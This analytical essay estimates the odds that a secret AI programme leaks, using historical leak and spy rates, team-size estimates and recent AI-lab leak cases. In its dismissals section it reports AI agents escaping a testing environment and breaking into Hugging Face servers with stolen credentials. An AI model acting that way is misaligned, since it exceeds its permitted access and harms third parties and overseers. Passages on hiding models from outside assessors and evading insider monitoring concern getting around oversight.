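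The headline claim is stronger than its numbers support. At the PRISM rate, 1,000 people have a 4 per cent chance of exposure in ten years and would need about 170 years to reach even odds. At the FBI rate, they would reach even odds in about three years. Five per cent may be a sensible limit for someone who must avoid being found out, but a group that exceeds it is still very likely to keep its secret. Under the model, small groups face little risk. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that 100 people would have about a 4 per cent chance of exposure in a century.

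### Two errors in the mathematics

Some secrets concern a single past event, and the people who know about it gradually die. Grimes tried to allow for this by replacing *N* with a number that falls over time. In one example he started with 5,000 people, halved the group every ten years and set *p* at 5 in a million. The calculated chance of exposure, *L*, rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then fell. But *L* cannot fall, because it is the chance that the secret has come out at any time so far.

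Readers noticed the error within days. The pseudonymous commenter nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the graph to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, described a simulation that located the fault: the formula calculated the risk as if the group had always been at its current, reduced size.

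Grimes (2016) accepted the point in *Correction* and replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time as the group changes. With the new formula, the chance of exposure in the example climbs and levels off at about 30 per cent. The results for groups of constant size stayed the same, so the error matters little for an AI programme that is still running, since its staff would probably be stable or growing.

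The other error affects very large groups. The Dutch sceptics' website Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016) pointed out that the average number of leaks per year should be *N* × *p*. Grimes instead used the chance of at least one leak, which is almost the same when leaks are rare but can never exceed one. As a result, no group in his model, however large, can reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in less than three years, and his estimates for the biggest imaginary conspiracies cluster between 3.15 and 3.7 years.

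*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) illustrates the problem. It restated roughly the same *p* per week. With about 887,000 drug company employees, the chance of a leak reached 95 per cent in 45 weeks, whereas with 714,000 it had taken more than three years in the original paper. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit.

The corrected formula for a constant group, L = 1 − exp(−*Npt*), is also easier to use. *N* × *t* is the number of person-years the secret has been held, so 500 people keeping it for ten years run the same risk as 5,000 people keeping it for one. For a growing group, *Npt* is replaced by the total person-years multiplied by *p*.

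### Is there any such thing as a typical leak rate?

Fixing the formula does not help much if *p* is wrong, and Grimes's three values for *p* differ by a factor of 60. Each value also depends on debatable choices about who was involved and when the secret began.

For PRISM, Grimes counted the entire staff of the NSA. Robbins thinks the number who knew about the programme could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, *p*, each person's chance of leaking, would be a hundred times higher. Grimes chose the large number deliberately because it makes each person look more discreet. But he also counted whole institutions when he applied *p* to supposed conspiracies such as a faked moon landing. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, suggests that a few hundred people might have been able to expose that one, about a thousandth of Grimes's figure.

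Grimes's later reply is that compartments cannot protect a scientific fraud, because outside scientists would check the results and find it. That is a fair answer for a hoax, but the holder of a covert AI lead need not publish anything for outsiders to check. For such a programme, a leak rate should be applied to the same kind of group it was calculated for, whether that is all employees or only those who know the secret. The PRISM rate is per employee, so applying it only to the inner circle of an AI programme would probably make the programme look much safer than it was.

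The model gives everyone in the inner circle the same access and temptation, but a systems administrator with a grievance may be a far greater risk than a contented engineer who sees one component. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, points out that some participants may not realise there is a secret. The value of *p* must also allow for leaks that nobody acts on. Other NSA insiders had raised the alarm about surveillance before Snowden, but he brought documents.

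The start dates are also uncertain. The Tuskegee study began in 1932, but Grimes counted from 1947 because he judged that the study became unethical only once penicillin was available. Hagen rightly objects that the calculation concerns how long people kept quiet, regardless of whether what they hid was ethical. Counting all 40 years lowers *p* to about 2.6 in a million, below the PRISM rate that Grimes had treated as his most cautious. The Tuskegee study is also an odd example of a secret, because the researchers published their findings in medical journals throughout. For the FBI laboratory, Grimes acknowledged that counting from its founding in 1932, instead of from 1992, would cut *p* by about a factor of ten.

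Even if all the headcounts and dates were exact, each case would still be a single event, and its timing would be partly luck. Grimes called his values lower bounds because he assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. But an unlucky group can lose its secret when exposure is still very unlikely. By the usual 95 per cent standard, one exposure after six years is compatible with a true rate 27 times lower than the fitted one, or five times higher.

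Ross also criticises the assumption that people leak independently. Someone who has kept quiet for ten years is probably more likely than a newcomer to keep quiet for another year, and a boss who can threaten subordinates affects what all of them do. Relatives can also draw one another into spying, as the Rosenberg and Greenglass families did. Such clustering makes a programme more likely to avoid leaks than the model predicts. If programmes of a certain type have one spy on average, 63 per cent of them will have at least one if spies act alone, but only 39 per cent will if spies always come in pairs.

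The most fundamental objection is that Grimes studied only secrets that had come out. Skepchick's blog post *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to claiming never to have seen a convincing toupee. Secrets that are still safe may be protected by stricter recruitment or harsher punishments, and leaving them out makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Grimes conceded that this might bias *p* upwards but expected his generous estimates of the number of people involved to outweigh it. Ross concludes that *p* cannot feasibly be estimated for unexposed secrets, because no ethics board would approve an experiment with realistic penalties for talking.

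Ross is right that a leak rate estimated from three scandals cannot be applied to every secret. But it is still useful to calculate how much the chance of a leak changes across a plausible range of rates, and to check whether any of those rates fits a case that Grimes did not use.

### Fifty, 500 and 5,000 people

Los Alamos provides a rate for spying instead of public disclosure. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) counts four known wartime spies there. There is no exact headcount, but the upper end of Wellerstein's rough estimate is 2,000 people. The laboratory operated for a little over two years before Hiroshima, which gives about 4,000 person-years, or one spy per 1,000 person-years. *p* is therefore 0.001, about 245 times the PRISM rate.

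The table applies both rates, and the FBI one, to groups of three sizes. It uses the corrected formula, *L* = 1 − exp(−*Npt*).

| People | Years | Chance at the PRISM rate | Chance at the FBI rate | Chance at the Los Alamos spy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.04% | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.2% | 12% | 39% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 22% | 63% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 71% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 4% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
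| 5,000 | 10 | 18% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Grimes's original formula gives the same results at the PRISM rate after rounding. At the Los Alamos rate, it gives a risk of only 86 per cent for 5,000 people over two years, because the formula has an artificial ceiling.

For 500 people over two years, the calculated chance of a leak ranges from less than half a per cent to nearly two-thirds, depending on the rate used. A holder willing to accept a 5 per cent risk could allow about 12,500 person-years of work at the PRISM rate but only 51 at the Los Alamos rate, which is roughly 25 people for two years. Cutting staff from 500 to 50 lowers the risk at any given rate, but the choice of rate makes much more difference, and nobody can look up the right one.

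The ten-year figures in the last column are probably too high. Fuchs was already a Soviet agent when he arrived. If the danger lies mainly in whom a programme hires, it is better to use a rate of one spy per 500 recruits. A group of 50 would then have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one spy, however long it worked, and the risk would grow only as new people joined. But Pasechnik and Vanunu turned against their work after years on the job, so time matters too. For most programmes, the risk probably lies between the results of the two calculations.

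Staff came and went, so the number of people who ever worked at Los Alamos must have been higher than the number there at any one time, and the share who spied must have been lower. Counting the entire Manhattan Project lowers the share far more. Adding Koval, Hiskey and McNutt brings the total to seven known spies among the roughly half a million people who Wellerstein estimates took part, or about one in 70,000. But most of those people had little to give away, so the Los Alamos figure is a better guide to what happens when a rival badly wants a secret that most of the technical staff understand.

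### Does the PRISM rate fit Bletchley Park?

Ultra is a useful check because Grimes did not use it to fit his model. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, and 29 years passed between the end of the war and the publication of Winterbotham's book in 1974. Ignoring deaths, that is 261,000 person-years of keeping the secret. At the PRISM rate, the chance of public exposure in that time is 1 − exp(−1.07), or about 66 per cent, and Grimes's original formula gives 65 per cent.

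At the PRISM rate, Bletchley had about a one in three chance of staying silent, so its silence is consistent with that rate. It rules out the FBI rate as a general rule, because that rate would have produced about 64 leaks. If 20,000 people knew, a total that makes a modest allowance for commanders, liaison officers and others who handled Ultra elsewhere, the chance of no leak before 1974 drops to about 9 per cent. That would suggest that wartime codebreakers were more discreet than the PRISM rate implies, which is plausible for people under a lifelong oath.

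Treating Winterbotham's book as the one leak in 261,000 person-years gives a rate of 3.8 per million person-years, close to Grimes's 4.09. Too much of this agreement is luck to rely on it, because Winterbotham was not on Bletchley's staff, his book was only partly a leak, and Grimes's figure rests on a headcount that is almost certainly wrong. Still, it makes a few leaks per million people per year look like a reasonable guess for the rate of public disclosure from a large, loyal workforce with a strong tradition of secrecy.

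The PRISM rate is far too low to be a good guide to spying. At that rate, Moscow would have had about a 7 per cent chance of gaining an informant among Bletchley's 9,000 people in two years, yet Cairncross was delivering decrypts within about a year of his arrival. The Los Alamos rate is too high. One recruit in 500 would mean 18 Soviet spies at Bletchley, where historians know of one. The known rates of spying in these two secret programmes differ by a factor of 18, even though the same foreign service was trying to get into both during the same war.

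### Separate rates for whistleblowers and spies

A whistleblower and a spy both break a promise to keep quiet, but the conditions that make each likely are almost entirely different. A whistleblower usually objects to the programme, expects an audience to care, and has to accept that colleagues will soon know someone has talked. Good pay, a popular cause or a trusted way to complain internally might make whistleblowing less likely. A spy may admire the programme and want a rival to have it too, or may just want money. Public indifference doesn't deter a spy, who hopes never to be noticed.

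The spying rate also depends on the rival. A country without the Soviet Union's communist contacts in the West would presumably have found fewer spies among the same staff. A leak rate for spies is therefore specific to one programme and one rival, and it could jump if the rival decided that AI was its most important target. Nobody recruits whistleblowers the way a rival recruits spies, although journalists may pursue a story once they have heard of it.

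Keeping the rates separate allows a rough estimate of whether a spy or a public leaker would expose a covert AI lead first. Let *s* be the yearly chance that a person becomes a spy and *w* the yearly chance that they go public. If both stay constant and neither affects the other, the chance that a spy comes first is *s*/(*s* + *w*), whatever the size of the group. With the Los Alamos rate for *s* and the PRISM rate for *w*, that is 99.6 per cent.

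Ultra gives a less extreme result. It had one known spy in at most 45,000 wartime person-years (9,000 people for five years), so *s* was at least 22 in a million. With the post-war disclosure rate of 3.8 in a million, the chance that a spy comes before an open disclosure is about 85 per cent. Both calculations use data from a time when the Soviet Union had unusually many admirers in the West, and a modern rival may have fewer. They also assume that staff are not outraged by their work. Still, open exposure would be more likely than espionage only if *s* were lower than *w*, and the estimates from both wartime programmes put *s* well above *w*.

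Undiscovered secrets distort *s* and *w* in opposite directions. Researchers can count nearly all the whistleblowers, because open exposures are public, but they cannot count the secret programmes that never had one. If nine similar programmes had each involved as many people as PRISM and stayed secret for as long, the real rate of public disclosure would be about a tenth of the rate estimated from PRISM alone.

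The estimated rate leaves out spies who were never identified. The public list of Los Alamos spies had three names until 2019, and adding Seborer's, more than seventy years after the spying, raised the estimated rate by a third. If historians have still identified only half of those who spied there, the true rate is double the one in the table. The risk for 50 people over two years would then be 18 per cent instead of 10, and for 500 people it would be 86 per cent instead of 63. Other programmes could still have a lower rate than Los Alamos, which is famous partly because so many spies got in. A laboratory that a rival tried and failed to penetrate might never be counted.

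## How many people would a hidden AI programme need?

Estimating the risk of a leak means multiplying a leak rate by a number of people, and for a hidden AI programme that number depends on who is counted. Following Bostrom, we can separate the people who build the system, the people who control it and the people who only supply money, chips or buildings. The builders know most about how it works. Those who control it may be very few and may not understand the methods, but they know how far ahead they are, which is the most important part of the secret. Suppliers can be numerous and know almost nothing, like most of the Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers.

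### How large are the laboratories?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the average at $106,920 per person per month, which implies about 5,300 employees. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives its annual revenue per employee as $6.6 million, which also implies at least 5,000 employees. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Tetley (2026).

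Many of these people sell products or run the business. Job advertisements give a rough idea of how many work in engineering and research. TrueUp, a website that tracks technology jobs, listed 406 openings at Anthropic, including 148 in software engineering and 26 in research. If the existing staff divide in the same proportions, Anthropic has about 2,300 engineers and researchers, of whom only about 340 are researchers. This is weak evidence, because companies advertise the jobs they are short of, and research and engineering overlap at an AI company.

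Author lists in technical reports are another guide to how many people it takes to build a model. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Much of that difference probably comes from how each company gives credit, since a short list may leave out the people who built the tools and a long one may include someone who helped for a week. Still, DeepSeek's list suggests that a few hundred people can build a model close to the frontier.

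A hidden programme would have to recruit from a much larger pool, which Scher estimated in June 2026 at between tens of thousands and tens of millions of people. The low end covers only the technical staff of the leading companies, while the high end includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company.

### How much can a few researchers do?

An important idea in AI can come from a very small group with little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all of them improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It estimated how much computing the experiments in each advance's original paper took, and found that eight H100 chips were enough for about half of the advances. By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that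 tracks computing, estimates that Anthropic alone probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025.

One of the 36 was the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, and Barnett estimates that their experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates that 16 H100s running efficiently would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, the 16 chips could repeat all the transformer experiments in about 40 minutes.

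Barnett's figures count only the experiments that appeared in each paper, so they exclude failed attempts, the earlier research each paper built on, most later tests on larger models, and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept to themselves. Some of the improvements took few operations but still needed a lot of hardware. One was ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, which its developers tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

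Small experiments may also become less useful. Barnett found that the amount of hardware used to develop new improvements had roughly doubled each year. If that continued, developing a typical improvement would take about 1,000 H100s by 2028. In a separate article, Epoch AI argues that the most valuable innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale, so a team with eight chips might have tested them and seen little benefit.

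A handful of people could make the discovery behind a covert AI lead, but they would need more help to turn it into a much stronger model. By Barnett's figures, companies trained their frontier models in 2025 on hardware equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Even if the new idea made training ten times cheaper, the programme would probably still need a large cluster to test the idea at scale and then run the finished system.

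### The people around the researchers

A large cluster needs engineers to keep thousands of chips working together and to restart a training run when it crashes. They can see how much computing a project uses and for how long, which reveals the project's size but not how capable the model is. But some are systems administrators with the kind of access Snowden had. Anyone running a hidden programme should assume these engineers will learn the secret and keep their number low.

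The people who build and maintain data centres need to know about power and cooling, but not what the chips will compute. Chip suppliers don't need to know either, although there are very few of them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory they need. Staff at these companies might wonder about a huge order from an unknown customer, but another order from Anthropic or OpenAI would not surprise them.

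Financing is also easier for a company that already spends heavily. In mid-2025 a set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so 10,000 of them would have cost about $310 million, plus the building and the electricity. Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, according to Fried, and more than $134 billion in cash and similar holdings. It could pay for a secret cluster of that size without telling any investor about the project, and most of its finance department would not need to know what the cluster was for.

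The company's suppliers could cause more difficulty. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing capacity, but they also own part of the company and compete with it. If the secret team worked in one of their data centres, a competitor's employees would maintain the machines. The company's lawyers are another problem. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and whoever decided whether investors had a right to hear about a hidden lead would have to know about it.

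The number of people who need the strictest security depends on what the holder is protecting. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, who points out that most work in a laboratory does not require access to the complete files of its best model. The most extreme measures, such as working in sealed rooms, would apply only to small groups. This is reassuring about theft but less so about exposure, because a person can discover how good a model is by using it, without access to the files.

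Security measures also add people. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA began to require two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data. The same rule in an AI programme would make it harder for one person to steal the model, but each sensitive job would need a second person who knew enough to judge the request. Gate guards can work without knowing what is inside, but investigators who watch the staff for suspicious behaviour probably need to know, because they have to recognise what would be worth stealing.

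The people in control could be a chief executive, a few deputies and perhaps some of the board, or, in a state programme, a minister and a few officials. A company would also have to deal with outsiders it had let in for other reasons. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, and would have a secure place to work on site. A secret team at OpenAI would have to hide its best model from these assessors or persuade them to keep quiet about it.

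### How does automation change the count?

AI systems already do much of the work at the laboratories that build them. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

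The extra code does not let one engineer do the work of 45. Some of it may be of little value, and engineers still have to decide what to build and wait for experiment results. Anthropic's estimate for research is much lower. In September 2026 it calculated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

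A simple formula shows what this could mean for a secret team. Suppose that the work would take *S* people without any help from AI, that AI does a share *a* of it, and that checking the AI's work takes a fraction *r* of the time that a person would have needed to do it. The number of people required is then:

S × (1 − a + ar)

With *a* at 0.26 and *r* at 0.1, a team of 300 shrinks to about 230. With *a* at 0.9, it shrinks to 57. The smaller team is a guess about what might soon be possible, since the 90 per cent figure covers only code. If checking took half as long as doing the work (an *r* of 0.5), the team would shrink only to 165, even with *a* at 0.9.

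There is good reason to doubt that hidden programmes will become this small, because competitors have AI too, and so far companies have used it to do more work instead of employing fewer people. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff in the same year that Anthropic's engineers were handing most of their coding to Claude. A team of 57 might do what 300 people did a few years ago, but that would not put it far ahead of a competitor with thousands of staff and equally good AI. It would need something the competitor lacked, such as a better method or much more computing power. A team that already had a much stronger model could perhaps keep its lead with very few people, because the model would be doing most of the research.

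Scher expects the balance between human and AI researchers to shift substantially within the next several years, and warns that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. AI systems would not necessarily be less likely to leak secrets.

### Estimates for a company and for a state

The estimates below cover two programmes, each lasting about two years. One is a secret team inside a company that openly develops AI, and the other is a separate state programme whose existence is secret. The table counts only people who understand that the programme has, or is trying to build, a large lead. The numbers are assumptions except where a source supplies a figure.

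| People in the know | Company, low | Company, middle | Company, high | State, low | State, middle | State, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 30 | 230 | 2,300 | 60 | 460 | 2,300 |
| Cluster operators | 5 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Security staff | 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Leaders, lawyers and finance staff | 10 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| Officials and outside assessors | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 300 |
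| Total | 50 | 320 | 2,700 | 120 | 700 | 3,500 |

For a company, the low estimate starts with 150 researchers and engineers, because some of the 200 people on DeepSeek's list did other jobs. If AI does 90 per cent of the work and checking takes a tenth of the time, about 30 people are left. The estimate also assumes that they use the company's existing data centres under an ordinary project name, and that no official or outside assessor knows. The middle estimate starts with 300 people, a little below the rough figure for Anthropic's researchers, and falls to 230 if AI does 26 per cent of the work. It also allows for a small group of government officials, since a company's leaders may well decide to tell the White House.

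The high estimate assumes that a company lets its whole technical staff use the secret model. This is plausible because, if AI writes most of the company's code, withholding the best model from 2,000 engineers makes them all work more slowly than they could. The company has to choose between keeping the secret well and getting the full benefit of its lead. If it chose speed, roughly 2,300 engineers and researchers would know about the model, and the company would rely on their loyalty much as Bletchley Park did.

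A state programme cannot borrow an existing laboratory's tools, data and experience, so its low and middle estimates start with 300 and 600 researchers and engineers, twice as many as the company estimates, and make the same allowances for automation. Published work would save the programme some effort, because the papers on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 describe their training methods in detail. The high estimate assumes that the state takes over all the technical staff of a company the size of Anthropic and that automation does not reduce the number needed. All three estimates include more security staff and officials than the company estimates do, because a government would probably screen everyone and several ministries would want to be involved.

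The state would also need people who are not in the table. The low estimate assumes that it puts the chips in an existing government data centre, with about 200 technicians and suppliers who do not know what the chips are for. The middle estimate adds 3,000 such people to build and run a new site, and the high estimate adds 20,000 for several sites. The whole workforce would then be about 320, 3,700 or 23,500. Even the largest is less than a fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. A company's secret team may need no extra builders, because the construction crews and chip suppliers already work for the company and have no reason to suspect anything.

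In the low estimates, a large share of the people who know the secret do no research. If AI did all the work of the researchers and engineers, 20 people at the company or 60 working for the state would still know. Either could reduce its number by doing without lawyers or investigators, but then it might break the law by mistake or fail to notice a spy.

### Could a state find the researchers?

The middle estimate for a state includes 460 researchers and engineers. If the worldwide pool is 20,000, which is within Scher's range, this is about 2 per cent of it. But no government could recruit from the whole pool. AI Frontiers cites data on where researchers took their first degrees, which suggest that nearly half of the top fifth of the field come originally from China. An American programme might be unable to complete background checks on many of them, and ordinary checks can take months or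 years. If it could clear only half of the pool, it would need almost 5 per cent of the people left, assuming they live in the United States or are willing to move there. The same data suggest that a Chinese programme would have a large supply of candidates, though many of them now work abroad.

Persuading people to join would also be hard. Anthropic's average cost per employee is almost $1.3 million a year, including shares and benefits, which is far above civil service pay. Employing 460 people at that rate would cost about $590 million a year. A large government could afford it, but paying a few hundred civil servants that much would stand out in any budget. Location could matter too: the policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. A government could appeal to patriotism, and in wartime it could order people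 to come, as the US Army did with many of the technicians at Los Alamos. In peacetime it might find it easier to recruit a whole team from a company and leave them in their own offices, so the state programme would begin to look like the secret team inside a company.

At the wartime Los Alamos rate of one spy per 1,000 person-years, the company, with an estimated 320 people in the know, would have about a 47 per cent chance of having at least one spy within two years. The state programme, with an estimated 700, would have about a 75 per cent chance. At Bletchley Park's wartime rate of 22 spies per million person-years, the chances would be only 1.4 and 3 per cent. Reducing the company's circle from 320 people to 50 would lower its risk to about 10 per cent at the Los Alamos rate, but most of that reduction depends on whether AI can do nearly all of the research.

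## How well do AI laboratories keep their secrets now?

Los Alamos and Bletchley Park were wartime government sites, and their staff could go to prison for talking. AI laboratories are companies whose employees can resign, join a competitor or talk to a journalist, and most of those who reveal secrets risk only their jobs and shares. An AI company should therefore leak more than Bletchley Park did. The record to December 2026 suggests that it does, although few of the known cases involved a secret that the company meant to keep for long.

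### An engineer at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer is Linwei Ding's from Google, which hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He took more than 1,000 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems for using other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. None of the seven categories of trade secret in the indictment was a trained model.

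Three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up was emailing Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month. Ding later founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could copy and improve on Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google had extensive security. It logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to employees who needed them, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. In December 2023 it noticed Ding uploading files from China, while a colleague was scanning his badge at the office door to make him appear to be in California. When an investigator questioned him, Ding said he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator did not learn about the earlier files.

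Google discovered the main theft on 29 December, 19 months after it began. According to The Wire China, Google's security staff had received a tip about what Ding was doing in Beijing, where he had pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in November. They then searched his network history and found the uploads. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

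In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that less than seven months later the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He saw evidence only of "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized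 and feeble".

The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government had imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him.

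Ding, a feeble and disorganised thief, therefore took Google's secrets for a year without being stopped, and Google found most of the theft only after he had promoted himself to investors. A spy for an intelligence service would have no reason to speak at a conference. The spy might also want much less than Ding did, since he could tell a foreign government briefly, by word of mouth, that a company was far ahead.

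Domestic competitors also want a laboratory's secrets. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Ordinary hiring between rivals could expose a covert AI lead even if the recruit brought no files.

### Models that became known early

Laboratories can keep an unreleased model fairly quiet for some months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. Outsiders expected a successor to GPT-3 and heard plenty of rumours, but few people outside the company and its partners knew how good the new model was. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February without saying which model it was.

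OpenAI had less success keeping its next big advance secret. In November 2023, while the board and the chief executive, Sam Altman, were fighting over control of the company, insiders told journalists about a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve simple mathematics problems. The project was later called Strawberry, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The press had learned of the work about ten months before the release. Many outsiders thought the rumour was overblown, so it is doubtful whether the first reports amounted to exposure.

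OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the Q* reports. One such leak a year at a company of that size would be one per 770 person-years, more than 300 times the PRISM rate that Grimes used. The comparison is rough, and it uses a year chosen because it had a leak. But it is a reason not to apply a rate from the NSA, where a leaker could expect prosecution, to a company where gossip about the next model is normal.

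The existence of Anthropic's Claude Mythos became public through carelessness. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that a draft announcement had been in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic's website software made uploaded files public by default, and nobody had changed the setting. Nearly 3,000 unpublished files were exposed, including logos, details of a retreat for European chief executives and a document whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Two outside security researchers separately found and reviewed the material.

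The draft named the model, Mythos, and described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. So outsiders learned how far ahead Anthropic believed it was, at least in that field. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing its most capable model so far and called it a step change, so there was little reason to doubt the leak.

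Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, the technical report that accompanied the announcement, is dated 7 April. The leak therefore came 30 days after internal use began and 12 days before the company announced the model. The six weeks between internal use and announcement were shorter than the three to nine months that the AI Futures Project essayist considered typical. Anthropic had also begun to let selected customers try the model, and the leaked page was a draft blog post with headings and a publication date, which a company planning to hide Mythos for two years would not have written.

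It might still have misconfigured a server. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that within days of the Mythos leak Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. These accidents don't fit well with the idea that spies and talkative insiders are the main danger. An employee caused the Mythos leak by mistake. Careful hiring would not have prevented it, but keeping the sensitive documents off the website's systems would have.

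### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers in disputes about what they told outsiders. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024), Woo and Palazzolo reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, but could not establish what either had leaked. Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo criticising the company's security. He later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comment.

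The second dispute, in October 2026, grew out of an accident. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in the evaluation group METR, which published a detailed report on its investigation in late August. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

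The three replied in an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had put its short-term interests ahead of safety.

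An outsider cannot say who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Neither side suggests that the researchers exposed a hidden model or a secret lead, but the case is relevant to how such exposure might happen. Safety staff need to discuss unreleased systems with outside evaluators, which gives them the knowledge and contacts to reveal a covert lead. The researchers warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI has probably made careless disclosure less likely, but it has also given those employees a reason to go to a journalist anonymously instead of to an approved evaluator.

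### Break-ins and copying from outside

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. *The New York Times* revealed the break-in in July 2024.

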